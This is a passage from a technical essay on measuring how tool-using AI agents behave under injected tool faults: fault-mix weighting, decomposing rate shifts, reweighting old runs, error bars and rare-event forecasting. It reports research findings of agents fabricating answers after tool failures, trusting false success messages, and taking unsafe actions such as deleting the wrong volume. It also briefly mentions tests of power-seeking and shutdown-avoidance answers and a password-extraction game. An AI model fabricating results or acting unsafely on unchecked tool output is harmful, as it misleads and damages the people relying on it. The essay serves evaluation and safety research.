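Iannillo and colleagues used public discussions among developers to decide how often to inject each fault. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 active repositories of MCP tool servers and took up to 200 recent bug reports and proposed code changes from each. Filtering left 57,240 discussion threads. GPT-4o labelled each thread by failure type and persistence, and two senior researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand to check the method.

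Most of the threads (42,411) described no failure. The fault mix is based on the 13,824 threads that had a usable label for both failure type and persistence. Of these failures, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. Permanent explicit errors made up 65.6% of the 13,824. The injector picks each combination of type and persistence in proportion to its share.

Iannillo and colleagues call the result a stress profile because it reflects what people report, which is mostly persistent, reproducible failures. Few developers open a bug report about a timeout that went away on the second try. This underreporting could have a large effect on the mix. If developers reported one permanent failure in two and one transient failure in 200, the 12,616 permanent and 104 transient reports would represent about 25,200 and 20,800 failures, close to an even split. In support of their mix,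 Iannillo and colleagues cite a study of 520 software faults from NASA missions, 61.4% of which recurred reliably. That supports the idea that persistent faults are common, but the share is well below the 91.3% in their mix.

The threads also can't show how often tools fail, because nobody counted the calls that worked. The experiment wasn't designed to match a real failure rate. At least one fault occurred in 395 of the 450 episodes run with this mix, which cut the agents' average task score by 60%.

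Bug reports probably miss many quiet faults too, since users can't report a wrong value they never notice. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) found that many confirmed faults produce replies with a valid structure, so a monitor that checks only for crashes and errors would miss them. Surveys of developers can fill part of the gap. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) surveyed 41 practitioners alongside its analysis of bug reports, and about 53% had encountered faults in tool calls. This still isn't a failure rate per call, which would require logs from working systems.

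Even with fixed weights, an agent's behaviour affects how many faults it meets. Permanent incorrect outputs had 12.5% of the weight in Iannillo and colleagues' mix but made up 28.9% of the 1,905 faults that occurred. Agents kept calling tools that seemed to work, and met an average of 7.5 faults in those episodes, compared with 4.2 in episodes with permanent explicit errors. Intermittent faults had 8.0% of the weight but occurred only six times, partly because the median episode contained two tool calls. The mix therefore describes the faults drawn for each episode much better than the faults that occur on each call. The experiment also provides almost no evidence about temporary faults.

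### Faults placed by hand

Each of the 6,800 tasks in *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) runs on programmed simulators and comes with a plan that names a fault and its trigger. The trigger can be a particular tool, the *n*th call, a pattern in the arguments or a seeded random draw. The faults are changes to tool interfaces, limits on the number of calls, timeouts, authorisation failures and misleading rewrites of error messages.

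With such a plan, a researcher could return an hour-old log exactly when the incident agent checks whether a volume is free. Randomly drawn failures might take thousands of episodes to produce the same situation. However, the resulting rate applies to a situation the researcher picked and doesn't measure how often it arises.

Reusing a seed replays the same fault plan, but the language model may still make different choices. If the agent makes one extra call early on, a fault set for the third call hits a different action. A badly chosen fault can make a test useless for comparing agents. Sigdel and Baral's three simple baseline agents each completed 25% of the tasks overall but none of those with authorisation failures or call limits, so those tasks showed no difference between the agents.

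*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) also uses fault types chosen by hand, including stale data and empty replies, but sets how often they occur instead of where. Before each call the injector draws a random number, and at medium intensity 15–20% of calls fail. An agent that makes more calls therefore meets more faults. Without faults, one of Gupta's agent designs made about two calls per scheduling task and five per travel task. If each call had a 20% chance of failing, the agent would have a 36% chance of meeting at least one fault in scheduling and 67% in travel. If the agent then does worse at travel, the reason may be that it met more faults, and only a count of the faults in each episode would show whether it did.

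Changing a single tool reply gives the tightest control. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) runs an agent with its real tools, records every reply, then runs the agent again on the recording with one reply altered. If the agent now behaves differently, the altered reply is very likely the reason. When Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios on the same recorded replies, every pass or fail result stayed the same. However, the recording doesn't contain replies to calls the agent didn't make the first time, so once the agent takes a new path, its calls go to the live tools. Mazumder and Lia therefore intend live comparisons for tools that only read data or run in a sandbox.

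### When a fault supports a claim about the agent

If a researcher injects a false success message and the agent believes it, the error has spread. This doesn't show that the agent ignored evidence of the failure, because the agent may never have seen any.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adopting a fault, which means treating a false fact as true, from adopting it despite timely evidence. The second requires $T_E < T_S$, where $T_E$ is the step at which evidence against the false fact has fully entered the agent's history and $T_S$ is the step at which the agent first uses that fact in a message or a tool call. The evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false reply, concern the same thing at the relevant time, and be untouched by the injection. Together with what the agent already knows, it must also be enough to contradict the false fact.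 For example, a shop's catalogue lists the versions of a product, but the agent can't use it to detect a wrong version in an order until it knows which catalogue entry matches the item.

He and colleagues also accept a test case only after showing that a permitted series of steps would reveal the evidence in time. This rules out the honest errors discussed earlier and leaves cases where the agent could have found the evidence, whether or not it looked.

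They ran five models on 120 such cases in a simulated airline and a simulated shop, totaling 1,191 runs with a fault. Each model first had to complete the same task without the fault. In one of the four types of fault, the airline's tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't, and the model could discover this by reading the reservation again. The table covers each model's first run of these cases. The split by time of evidence follows from the percentages He and colleagues give for each model.

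| When the evidence appeared | Runs | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the agent used the false report | 57 | 17 |
| After the agent used it | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

The agents accepted the false report in 101 runs (72%). Contrary evidence appeared in 44 of these, 17 times before the agent had used the report and 27 times afterwards. Agents accepted the report in every run where they hadn't checked in time, and in 30% of runs where they had. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and accepted the report once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the evidence in its 30 runs and accepted the report every time, so it failed because it didn't check, rather than because it trusted the report despite contrary evidence.

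Because the agents decided whether to check, the table can't prove that checking prevented the error. He and colleagues got stronger evidence from a further experiment, in which they made a small change to the interface by removing a cue that had prompted agents to read the reservation back. In 115 matched runs with the same models and the same fault, the number with timely evidence fell from 54 to zero, and the number that adopted the fault rose from 76 (66%) to all 115.

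Agents can miss a fault even when they have the evidence to detect it. Another fault moved the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight, and the same reply included the correct outbound date. The agents adopted the impossible date in all 149 runs. They had the evidence in time in every run, so the claim that they overlooked it holds for this fault.

If an agent has a duty to make an available check before it acts, all 101 runs with the false success message are failures, but builders would have to fix them in different ways. Requiring a fresh reading after every change could help in the 84 runs where the evidence came late or never, but not in the 17 where the agent already had it. Adopting a fault is also broader than acting unsafely, since an agent that only tells a customer, wrongly, that the flight has changed has made no forbidden tool call. In 26 of the 27 runs where the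 evidence came late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report by the end. An agent that corrects itself late may still have time to change a flight, but one that learns too late that a disk was in use can't undo a permanent deletion.

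## How is the effect of a shift calculated?

An agent that handles error messages well but believes false reports of success will look safe where most tool failures produce error messages. In an environment where tools often report success without having done anything, its unsafe action rate will rise, even if it handles each kind of fault exactly as before. The rate can also rise because the agent handles some kind of fault worse than before. A builder needs to know which of these happened, and simple algebra can separate them.

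### The overall rate as a weighted average

Suppose every episode of the incident agent contains exactly one fault: a loud error from the restart tool, an hour-old reading from the log reader, or a false success from the switching tool. Let $P_k$ be the share of episodes to which the environment assigns fault type $k$ under reference conditions, and let $r_{P,k}$ be the share of those episodes in which the agent acts unsafely. The overall rate per episode is then

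$$R_P = \sum_k P_k\, r_{P,k}.$$

Under shifted conditions, the shares become $Q_k$, the rates become $r_{Q,k}$, and the overall rate is $R_Q = \sum_k Q_k\, r_{Q,k}$. Episodes with no fault can be one more type. Episodes with two faults should also be their own type, because the first fault can change how the agent treats the second, as in the cascading shifts that Lv and colleagues describe.

The table gives invented numbers for two agent designs. Design A rarely acts unsafely after an error message but tends to trust reports of success. Design B checks such reports more often but is more likely to try a risky workaround after an error.

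| Fault | Reference share | Shifted share | Design A unsafe | Design B unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loud error | 80% | 40% | 1% | 3% |
| Stale reading | 15% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| False success | 5% | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| Overall, reference mix | | | 2.4% | 3.15% |
| Overall, shifted mix | | | 9.2% | 4.2% |

Design A's reference rate is $0.80 \times 1\% + 0.15 \times 4\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 2.4\%$. With the shifted mix, the rate is $0.40 \times 1\% + 0.20 \times 4\% + 0.40 \times 20\% = 9.2\%$, almost four times as high, although the 1%, 4% and 20% rates have not changed.

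Real agents' failure rates vary by fault type about as much as this. The four agents in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of runs where a tool was set to return partial data, and in 6.1% of runs where a database was locked. The same agents would fabricate answers in about 9% of runs if partial data made up a tenth of the faults and locked databases the rest, and in about 35% if those proportions were reversed. These are rates of false statements, not of unsafe tool calls. Some of the gap may come from differences in the tasks, since not every fault suited every task. But the tasks don't explain all of it, because misleading partial data still led to far more fabrication than a refusal of access when the researchers kept the injection point the same and varied only what the tool returned.

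### Mix shift and behaviour shift

To split the change in the overall rate, add and subtract the rate the agent would have had if it had met the new mix with its old behaviour, $\sum_k Q_k\, r_{P,k}$. This gives

$$R_Q - R_P = \underbrace{\sum_k (Q_k - P_k)\, r_{P,k}}_{\text{mix shift}} + \underbrace{\sum_k Q_k\,(r_{Q,k} - r_{P,k})}_{\text{behaviour shift}}.$$

Suppose Design A's unsafe rate on false successes also rises from 20% to 30% in the shifted environment, perhaps because the messages there are more detailed. Its overall rate then rises by 10.8 points to 13.2%. The mix shift accounts for 6.8 of those points: fewer loud errors subtract 0.4, more stale readings add 0.2 and more false successes add 7.0. The behaviour shift accounts for the other 4.0, which is the 10-point increase multiplied by the 40% of episodes that have false successes.

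Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, traces the formula to the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who in 1955 divided the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to their ages and a part due to the death rates at each age. Economists use the same algebra to calculate how much of a wage gap remains after accounting for education. Frank stresses that the split is arithmetic and describes a change without explaining it. Interpreting it causally requires a further assumption about what would have stayed the same. In a synthetic environment, the mix term can be interpreted causally with fair confidence, because the researcher sets the mix and can assign faults to tasks at random. The behaviour term is the remainder and can have many causes.

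The split also depends on a convention. One could just as well measure the mix shift with the new rates and the behaviour shift with the old mix. One could also give each term the average of its two possible values, or report the overlap separately. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which analyses a change in exposure to AI since 2021, reports the overlap separately in its main results and uses the averaged version as an alternative. For Design A, these conventions divide the same 10.8 points very differently.

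| Convention | Mix | Behaviour | Overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old rates for mix, new mix for behaviour | 6.8 | 4.0 | – |
| New rates for mix, old mix for behaviour | 10.3 | 0.5 | – |
| Average of these | 8.55 | 2.25 | – |
| Overlap reported separately | 6.8 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The disagreement comes from the 3.5-point overlap, which exists only because false successes became both more common and more dangerous. The convention in the first row seems the most useful for testing agents. Its mix term is the rise that someone could have predicted from the reference runs and the new mix, before running anything in the new environment. Its behaviour term is how far that prediction falls short of the actual rise. The rates for each fault don't depend on the convention, so readers can calculate any of these splits if a report includes them.

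The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the faults, a choice that is easier to overlook. Suppose some false successes are easy to check and others are hard, and Design A acts unsafely in 10% of the easy episodes and 40% of the hard ones. If two thirds are easy under reference conditions, its rate for false successes is 20%. If only one third are easy under shifted conditions, the rate is 30%, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. If the researcher counted easy and hard false successes as separate types, making four fault types instead of three, the whole 10.8 points would count as mix shift. Before concluding that an agent has begun to behave differently, a researcher should check whether the mix of faults within each type has changed.

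### When the better design depends on the mix

Design A is safer than Design B under the reference mix, with a rate of 2.4% against 3.15%. Under the shifted mix it is less safe, at 9.2% against 4.2%, even without any change in behaviour. At a fraction $t$ of the way from the reference mix to the shifted mix, Design A's rate is $2.4 + 6.8t$ percent and Design B's is $3.15 + 1.05t$ percent. The rates are equal at $t \approx 0.13$, when about 9.6% of episodes contain a false success. This tie point also depends a little on the share of episodes with stale readings, $s$. The designs tie when false successes make up $(2 - 3s)/16$ of episodes, which is 12.5% with no stale readings and 8.75% when stale readings make up a fifth.

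A builder choosing between these designs therefore doesn't need to know the exact deployment mix, only whether false successes are clearly rarer or clearly more common than about one episode in ten. If nobody knows that, the result to report is the threshold rather than which design is better.

Published rankings of language models can be just as fragile. *BenchScope* (2026) took a leaderboard that combined six tests of ability and drew 10,000 sets of random weights. With moderate changes to the weights, a different model came first 19% of the time. Removing one test that largely duplicated another moved the leader to fourth place. The choice of tests affected the ranking more than the choice of weights, which suggests that leaving a fault type out of a safety test may do more harm than getting its share wrong.

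### Reusing old runs for a new mix

If only the mix of fault types has changed, the new rate can be estimated by reweighting the old runs. Each run's weight is the new share of its fault type divided by the old share. In the example, the weights are 0.5 for a loud error, 1.33 for a stale reading and 8 for a false success.

In 1,000 reference runs of Design A, the expected numbers of unsafe episodes are 8 among the 800 with loud errors, 6 among the 150 with stale readings and 10 among the 50 with false successes. The weighted total is $8 \times 0.5 + 6 \times 1.33 + 10 \times 8 = 92$ per 1,000, or 9.2%. The calculation needs no new runs, but the estimate depends heavily on the 50 runs with false successes. One more unsafe episode among them would raise the reweighted rate by 0.8 points, compared with 0.05 points for one more among the loud errors.

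The effective sample size expresses this cost as the number of fresh runs under the new mix that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual approximation is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of run $i$. Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 3,667, so the 1,000 old runs are worth about 273 new ones. That is a severe loss by the standards of *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which reweighted test questions to compare language models more fairly. Across 120 comparisons, its median effective sample size was 90% of the real one, and only five fell below half.

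Even 273 may be too high. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) showed that the approximation rests on several doubtful steps and ignores the outcome being measured, so the same weights can work well for one outcome and very badly for another. In this example, if the schedule fixes the number of runs with each fault, 273 would be right for an agent that was equally unsafe under every fault. Design A's outcomes vary most under false successes, where the old runs are scarcest, so its 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 144. Design B's have one of about 206.

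The formula can also be too pessimistic, because its result can never exceed the number of runs. Elvira and colleagues note that a well-chosen set of runs can be worth more than its size. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 runs of Design A with the shifted mix and wants its rate under the reference mix. The formula gives 582 runs, but they are actually worth about 1,025. They include 400 false successes, which cause much of the uncertainty, and 400 loud errors, which is plenty for a fault that rarely leads to an unsafe action. So if the final mix is uncertain, it makes sense to run the dangerous faults more often than they are expected to occur and give them less weight afterwards. If they are run less often instead, a danger that turns out to be common has to be estimated from a few old runs.

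### What old runs cannot reveal

Reweighting assumes that the agent responds to each fault as it did before. If Design A's rate for false successes has risen to 30%, the true overall rate is 13.2%, but reweighting the old runs still gives 9.2%, however many there are. The 4.0-point difference is the behaviour shift, and only runs in the new environment can reveal it. But a researcher doesn't have to repeat the entire test. New runs with false successes are the most valuable, because that fault is common in the new environment and a change in the agent's response to it would have the largest effect.

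A fault type that nobody tested is harder to handle, because its old share is zero and calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. The effective sample size doesn't reflect this gap. Suppose 10% of the faults in the new environment are of an untested type, such as a restart that finishes although its confirmation never arrives, and the rest follow the shifted mix. Every weight on the old runs shrinks by a tenth, but this change cancels out of the formula, so the effective sample size is still 273. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar problem with reweighting existing responses to compare language-model systems. Smoothing extreme weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the actual sample size to over 80%, but this didn't guarantee a correct ranking, because the old data covered some of the relevant cases poorly.

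If someone knows the share $u$ of untested faults, they can at least bound the overall rate. Let $R$ be the rate over the tested types in their new proportions. The agent might act unsafely in none of the untested episodes or in all of them, so

$$(1-u)R \;\le\; R_Q \;\le\; (1-u)R + u.$$

With $u = 10\%$, and no change in how the designs treat the tested faults, Design A's rate lies between 8.3% and 18.3%, and Design B's between 3.8% and 13.8%. The ranges overlap, but the tested faults add 4.5 points less to Design B's rate than to Design A's. Design A could therefore be safer overall only if Design B acted unsafely at least 45 percentage points more often than Design A in the untested episodes. A builder may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

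Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, adapted the split for models that make predictions in a way that accounts for this limitation. One of their models, trained on census data from West Virginia, predicts whether people have jobs. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% of the time in Maryland. Behaviour can only be compared on kinds of people common enough in both states, so the researchers define a shared mix that gives each kind a weight proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are its shares in the two states. A kind missing from either state gets a weight of zero. They measure the behaviour shift on the shared mix and divide the mix shift into two steps, from the old mix to the shared one and from the shared one to the new one. Poor performance on unfamiliar cases appears in the second step.

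For Design A, the shared mix has 67.2% loud errors, 21.6% stale readings and 11.2% false successes, and 1.1 of the 10.8 points count as behaviour shift. This is well below the 4.0 points found earlier because the shared mix gives little weight to a fault that was rare under reference conditions. The method is meant for diagnosis, and Cai and colleagues link each part to a remedy. If familiar but difficult cases have become more common, the builder can give them more weight in training. If performance has worsened on cases found in both environments, or the new environment has unfamiliar cases, the builder will probably need new data.

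### The worst mix

When nobody can predict the mix, a researcher can report the highest rate that any plausible mix would produce. If every mix is possible, the worst one consists entirely of the most dangerous fault, so the worst-case rate is the largest $r_k$. With the original rates, that is 20% for Design A and 6% for Design B. But few environments have tools that fail in only one way, and a builder who prepared for such an environment might neglect common errors.

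It is often more useful to limit how far the mix can move. If at most a share $\delta$ of episodes can change from one fault to another, the worst change turns the safest faults into the most dangerous one, and the rate becomes

$$R_P + \delta\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min}),$$

provided the reference mix has enough of the safest faults to replace. If 10% of episodes can change, the worst case is 4.3% for Design A and 3.45% for Design B. Design A's worst case is lower only when $\delta$ is below about 4.7%, so its better reference rate gives very little protection against a change in the mix.

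The worst case depends on how the researcher divides the faults. Separating the false successes that are hard to check, as in the earlier example, raises Design A's worst case over all mixes from 20% to 40%, even though the runs are the same. When each measured rate comes from few runs, the highest one also tends to be an overestimate. The worst case covers only the tested faults, and untested ones might be worse.

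### The mix the environment schedules

The shares in all these formulas must come from the schedule that assigns faults to episodes, not from a count of the faults agents encountered. Agents influence which faults they encounter, so a count would reflect the agent as well as the environment.

In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, three agent frameworks ran the same tasks with the same weighted list of faults. The framework that repeatedly planned a batch of calls and then executed it met 8.6 faults per run on average, against 2.3 and 1.8 for the other two, and accounted for 68% of all faults. Adjusting for the number of faults would not have made the comparison fairer. Among completed runs with at least one fault, scores did not fall as the number of faults rose, partly because an agent that keeps calling tools meets more faults but also produces more of an answer. Iannillo and colleagues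 therefore compare the conditions as assigned.

Suppose the shifted environment assigns a false success to 400 of 1,000 episodes, and a new version of Design A learns to do without the switching tool in half of those 400. It acts unsafely in 40 of the 200 episodes in which it still uses the tool and in none of the others. Its unsafe rate across all 400 assigned episodes is 10%, down from 20%, which is an improvement in behaviour. Its rate across only the 200 episodes in which it met the fault is still 20%, and false successes appear to have become half as common. The overall rate is the same either way, but the second method makes a change in the agent's behaviour look like a change in the environment.

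Where a fault is placed affects how easily the agent can avoid it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two faults tied to a particular tool took effect in 71% and 74% of their trials, while timeouts and corrupted results, which were not tied to one tool, took effect in 99% and 97%. The study excluded trials in which the fault did not take effect, which changes the mix of faults in the remaining trials.

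Drawing faults at each step, as Gupta did, doesn't fix the mix of faults per episode either. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) also draws faults this way. It shares a set of random seeds between the methods it compares, but the seed for each fault also depends on the method and the recovery attempt, so two methods may face different faults at the same step. A researcher who wants a stated mix over episodes can instead choose each episode's fault type and target before the agent starts.

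### A natural set and a stress set

A schedule that imitates ordinary conditions contains few of the most dangerous faults, so researchers can also run a less realistic schedule full of them and report the two results separately. Mohammadi Ruzbahani (2026), in *Gather or Act?*, did this in a simulated chemical plant. The study tested fixed procedures and trained statistical models rather than language-model agents, but they faced a problem close to the incident agent's. The readings from a group of sensors stop changing, either because a network link has failed or because the module that digitises the readings has frozen. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes and replacing the module about an hour. The wrong repair leaves the plant running on stale readings as it drifts towards an emergency shutdown. The system has to choose between starting a repair at once and first running a two-minute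 trace of the link, which would usually identify the cause.

Each set has 1,000 simulated episodes. The natural set follows the simulator's ordinary distribution of incidents. The stress set contains more incidents in which the right repair and the time left depend on the evidence, gives more weight to certain parts of the plant, and removes the backup channel from about half the episodes. With a backup, the system can easily switch channels and see whether fresh readings arrive.

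| | Natural set | Stress set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Link faults | 35% | 35% |
| Module faults | 20% | 35% |
| Sensor faults | 25% | 10% |
| Process disturbances | 20% | 20% |
| Episodes without a backup channel | 0% | 51.9% |
| Test decisions that affect the chance of a shutdown | 15% | 33% |

Mohammadi Ruzbahani scores each decision by its regret, which is how many more penalty points it incurs than the best available action, with a shutdown counting as 100 points. In the natural set, average regret was 1.39 for always waiting five minutes, 1.42 for investigating first and 1.53 for acting first. In the stress set, waiting was worst at 6.50, compared with 6.35 for acting first and 3.40 for investigating first. The differences in the natural set are too small to rank the three procedures, so someone who had seen only that set would have had no reason to reject waiting.

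The main experiment compared two ways of training a model to choose actions. One used the penalty for each action given the true cause of the incident, which is unavailable when the system chooses. The other averaged the penalties over both possible causes, weighted by each cause's probability given the evidence. Averaging reduced regret by 11% in the stress set, from 2.20 to 1.95, but made almost no difference in the natural set (1.08 and 1.06). Nearly all of the gain came from decisions without a backup channel, where regret fell by 0.54 points. With a backup, regret rose by 0.07, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

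Mohammadi Ruzbahani never pools the two sets. Pooling them would give an average improvement of about 0.16 points, but that figure depends on 60% of the test decisions coming from the stress set. Labelling more stress episodes would make the improvement look larger without any change in the plant or the model. Reweighting the natural set could not reproduce the stress result, because nearly all the gain came from episodes without a backup channel, and the natural set has none.

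A possible safeguard also had different results in the two sets. It allowed models to gather evidence only when the predicted advantage of gathering was at least one point. Without it, models sometimes gathered evidence when acting at once would have been at least 10 points better. In the stress set's validation data, the safeguard cut the share of such decisions in which the model gathered from 37% to 25%, with almost no change in average regret. In the natural set, it increased regret by 0.12 points.

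## How much error does a measured rate carry?

Suppose a researcher runs Design A from the earlier example 1,000 times under reference conditions and finds 24 unsafe episodes. The measured rate is 2.4%, but another 1,000 runs might give 19 or 30. The researcher, or a language model acting as judge, may also have labelled some episodes wrongly. More runs reduce the error due to chance but not the error due to wrong labels.

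### Intervals for rare events

If runs are independent and the true rate is $r$, the rate measured from $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$, which is about 0.5 percentage points here. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate.

That interval works badly when unsafe actions are rare. With none in 300 runs, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, as if 300 clean runs proved an agent perfectly safe. The Wilson interval avoids this by working backwards. It contains every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured rate $\hat r$. Solving for the two ends, with $z = 1.96$, gives

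$$\frac{\hat r + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 24 unsafe episodes in 1,000, the interval runs from 1.6% to 3.5%, which includes Design B's rate of 3.15%. For 10 unsafe episodes among the 50 with false successes, it runs from 11% to 33%. The reweighted estimate for the shifted mix depends mainly on those 50 episodes, so it is just as uncertain.

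If an agent takes no unsafe action in $n$ independent runs, a researcher can rule out rates above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This approximation is called the rule of three. For example, an agent with a true rate of 1% would get through 300 runs without an unsafe action about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. To claim with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher needs about 3,000 runs with no unsafe action.

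Comparing two designs takes more runs than most people expect. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. The number of runs per design is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{r_A(1-r_A) + r_B(1-r_B)}{(r_A - r_B)^2}.$$

Under the reference mix, distinguishing Design A's 2.4% from Design B's 3.15% takes about 7,500 runs of each design. Under the shifted mix, distinguishing 9.2% from 4.2% takes about 390 runs of each. With 500 runs of each, the chance of detecting the difference under the reference mix is only about 11%. Finding no significant difference there would therefore be very weak evidence that the designs are equally safe. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does this calculation and has a simulation mode for cases where both models tend to fail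 on the same items.

### Tasks, repeats and pairs

All these numbers depend on runs being independent, and repeated runs of one task are not. If an agent is unsafe in 2% of runs and is tested ten times on each of 100 tasks, the standard error depends on how the risk is spread across tasks. If every task carries the same 2% risk, repeats are as informative as new tasks and the standard error is 0.44 points. If the agent always acts unsafely on 2% of tasks and never on the others, repeats add no information and the standard error is 1.4 points, the same as for 100 runs. The rule of three has the same problem. If repeats always agree, 300 clean runs on 30 tasks can't rule out that the agent acts unsafely on nearly 10% of tasks.

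The design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, measures this loss, where $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models editing program files, used 36 tasks with 13 repeats each. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and the outcome, so the 468 comparisons carried only as much information as 38 to 195 independent ones. Only adding tasks would have reduced the error much. Miller found a similar loss on a reading test in which many questions share a passage, where allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

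The simplest remedy is to calculate the share of unsafe runs for each task and then treat each task, rather than each run, as one observation. If several tasks are variations of one template, it is safer to treat the template as the observation.

Pairing recovers some of the lost precision. When both designs run the same tasks with the same scheduled faults, the researcher can analyse the difference on each task, and the tasks' own difficulty cancels out. The standard error of the difference is

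$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,\rho_{AB}\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where $\rho_{AB}$ is the correlation between the two designs' results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 7,500 runs fall to about 3,800. How much pairing saves depends on where the danger lies. If both designs act unsafely on the same few tasks, the correlation is high. If each has a small, equal chance of a slip on every task, it is zero and pairing saves nothing.

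New tasks usually add more precision than repeats. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, a second run of each task cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. But repeats also show whether an agent is unsafe every time on a few tasks or occasionally on all of them. Suppose two agents are each unsafe in 10% of runs, so they look identical when each task is run once. One deletes the wrong volume every time it gets one particular task in ten, so its builder can find that task and fix the problem. The other has a 10% chance of deleting the wrong volume on any task, so a clean run doesn't show that the next run of the same task will be safe.

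Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores 15 agents on measures that include whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. The paper behind the tracker, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), calls this consistency and separates it from safety, which concerns how severe the failures are. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, which is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when half succeed. The agents' consistency scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80, because failing every run of a task also counts as consistent.

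The researchers corrected this formula after readers pointed out that the original gave a zero to every task whose runs didn't all have the same result. The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average with five runs per task and 0.1 with ten, so scores are comparable only when the number of runs per task is the same.

### Behaviour too rare to observe

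Direct counting is impractical for very rare behaviour. Reliably estimating a probability of around 1 in 100,000 may take a million samples, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed extrapolating from a much smaller test instead.

Their method starts from the probability $p$ that a model's response to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces only harmless responses in a short test may still have a $p$ of 0.1%, which a yes-or-no result would not show. They convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and compute the share of queries $S(\psi)$ that score above each value. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that for many distributions $\log S(\psi)$ is nearly linear in the upper tail, $\log S(\psi)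 \approx a\psi + b$. They fit this line to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to $1/n$ then gives the score that one query in $n$ should exceed, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of tasks multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose one task in 100 gives an agent at least a 0.1% chance of acting unsafely ($10^{-3}$), and one in 1,000 gives it at least a 1% chance ($10^{-2}$). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 3 to 2. Repeating that reduction gives a forecast of $10^{-1.33}$, or 4.6%, for the worst of 10,000 tasks and $10^{-0.89}$, or 13%, for the worst of 100,000.

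Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. They also used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying data out, with up to 90,000 system prompts. Their forecast of the highest probability of a dangerous answer was off by 0.05 on average. However, choosing a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question is different from calling a tool. In most of the tests, they could also read the probability of a fixed answer directly from the model, but an agent's deletion may depend on thirty earlier tool replies, so a researcher would have to estimate $p$ for each task by repeating whole episodes.

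The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the straight line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set and left changes in the query distribution for later work.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that these assumptions can fail on ordinary data. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Forecasts tend to be too low when deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test set lacks. In their grid world, about 0.15% of layouts contain many traps. A test set of 96 layouts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 contains about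 three, and the agent's scores on the other layouts don't show how it will handle them. The error was larger when the test and deployment inputs differed in kind. In a game where users try to extract a password, they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, and the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Agents facing new kinds of tool failure will probably encounter this kind of shift.

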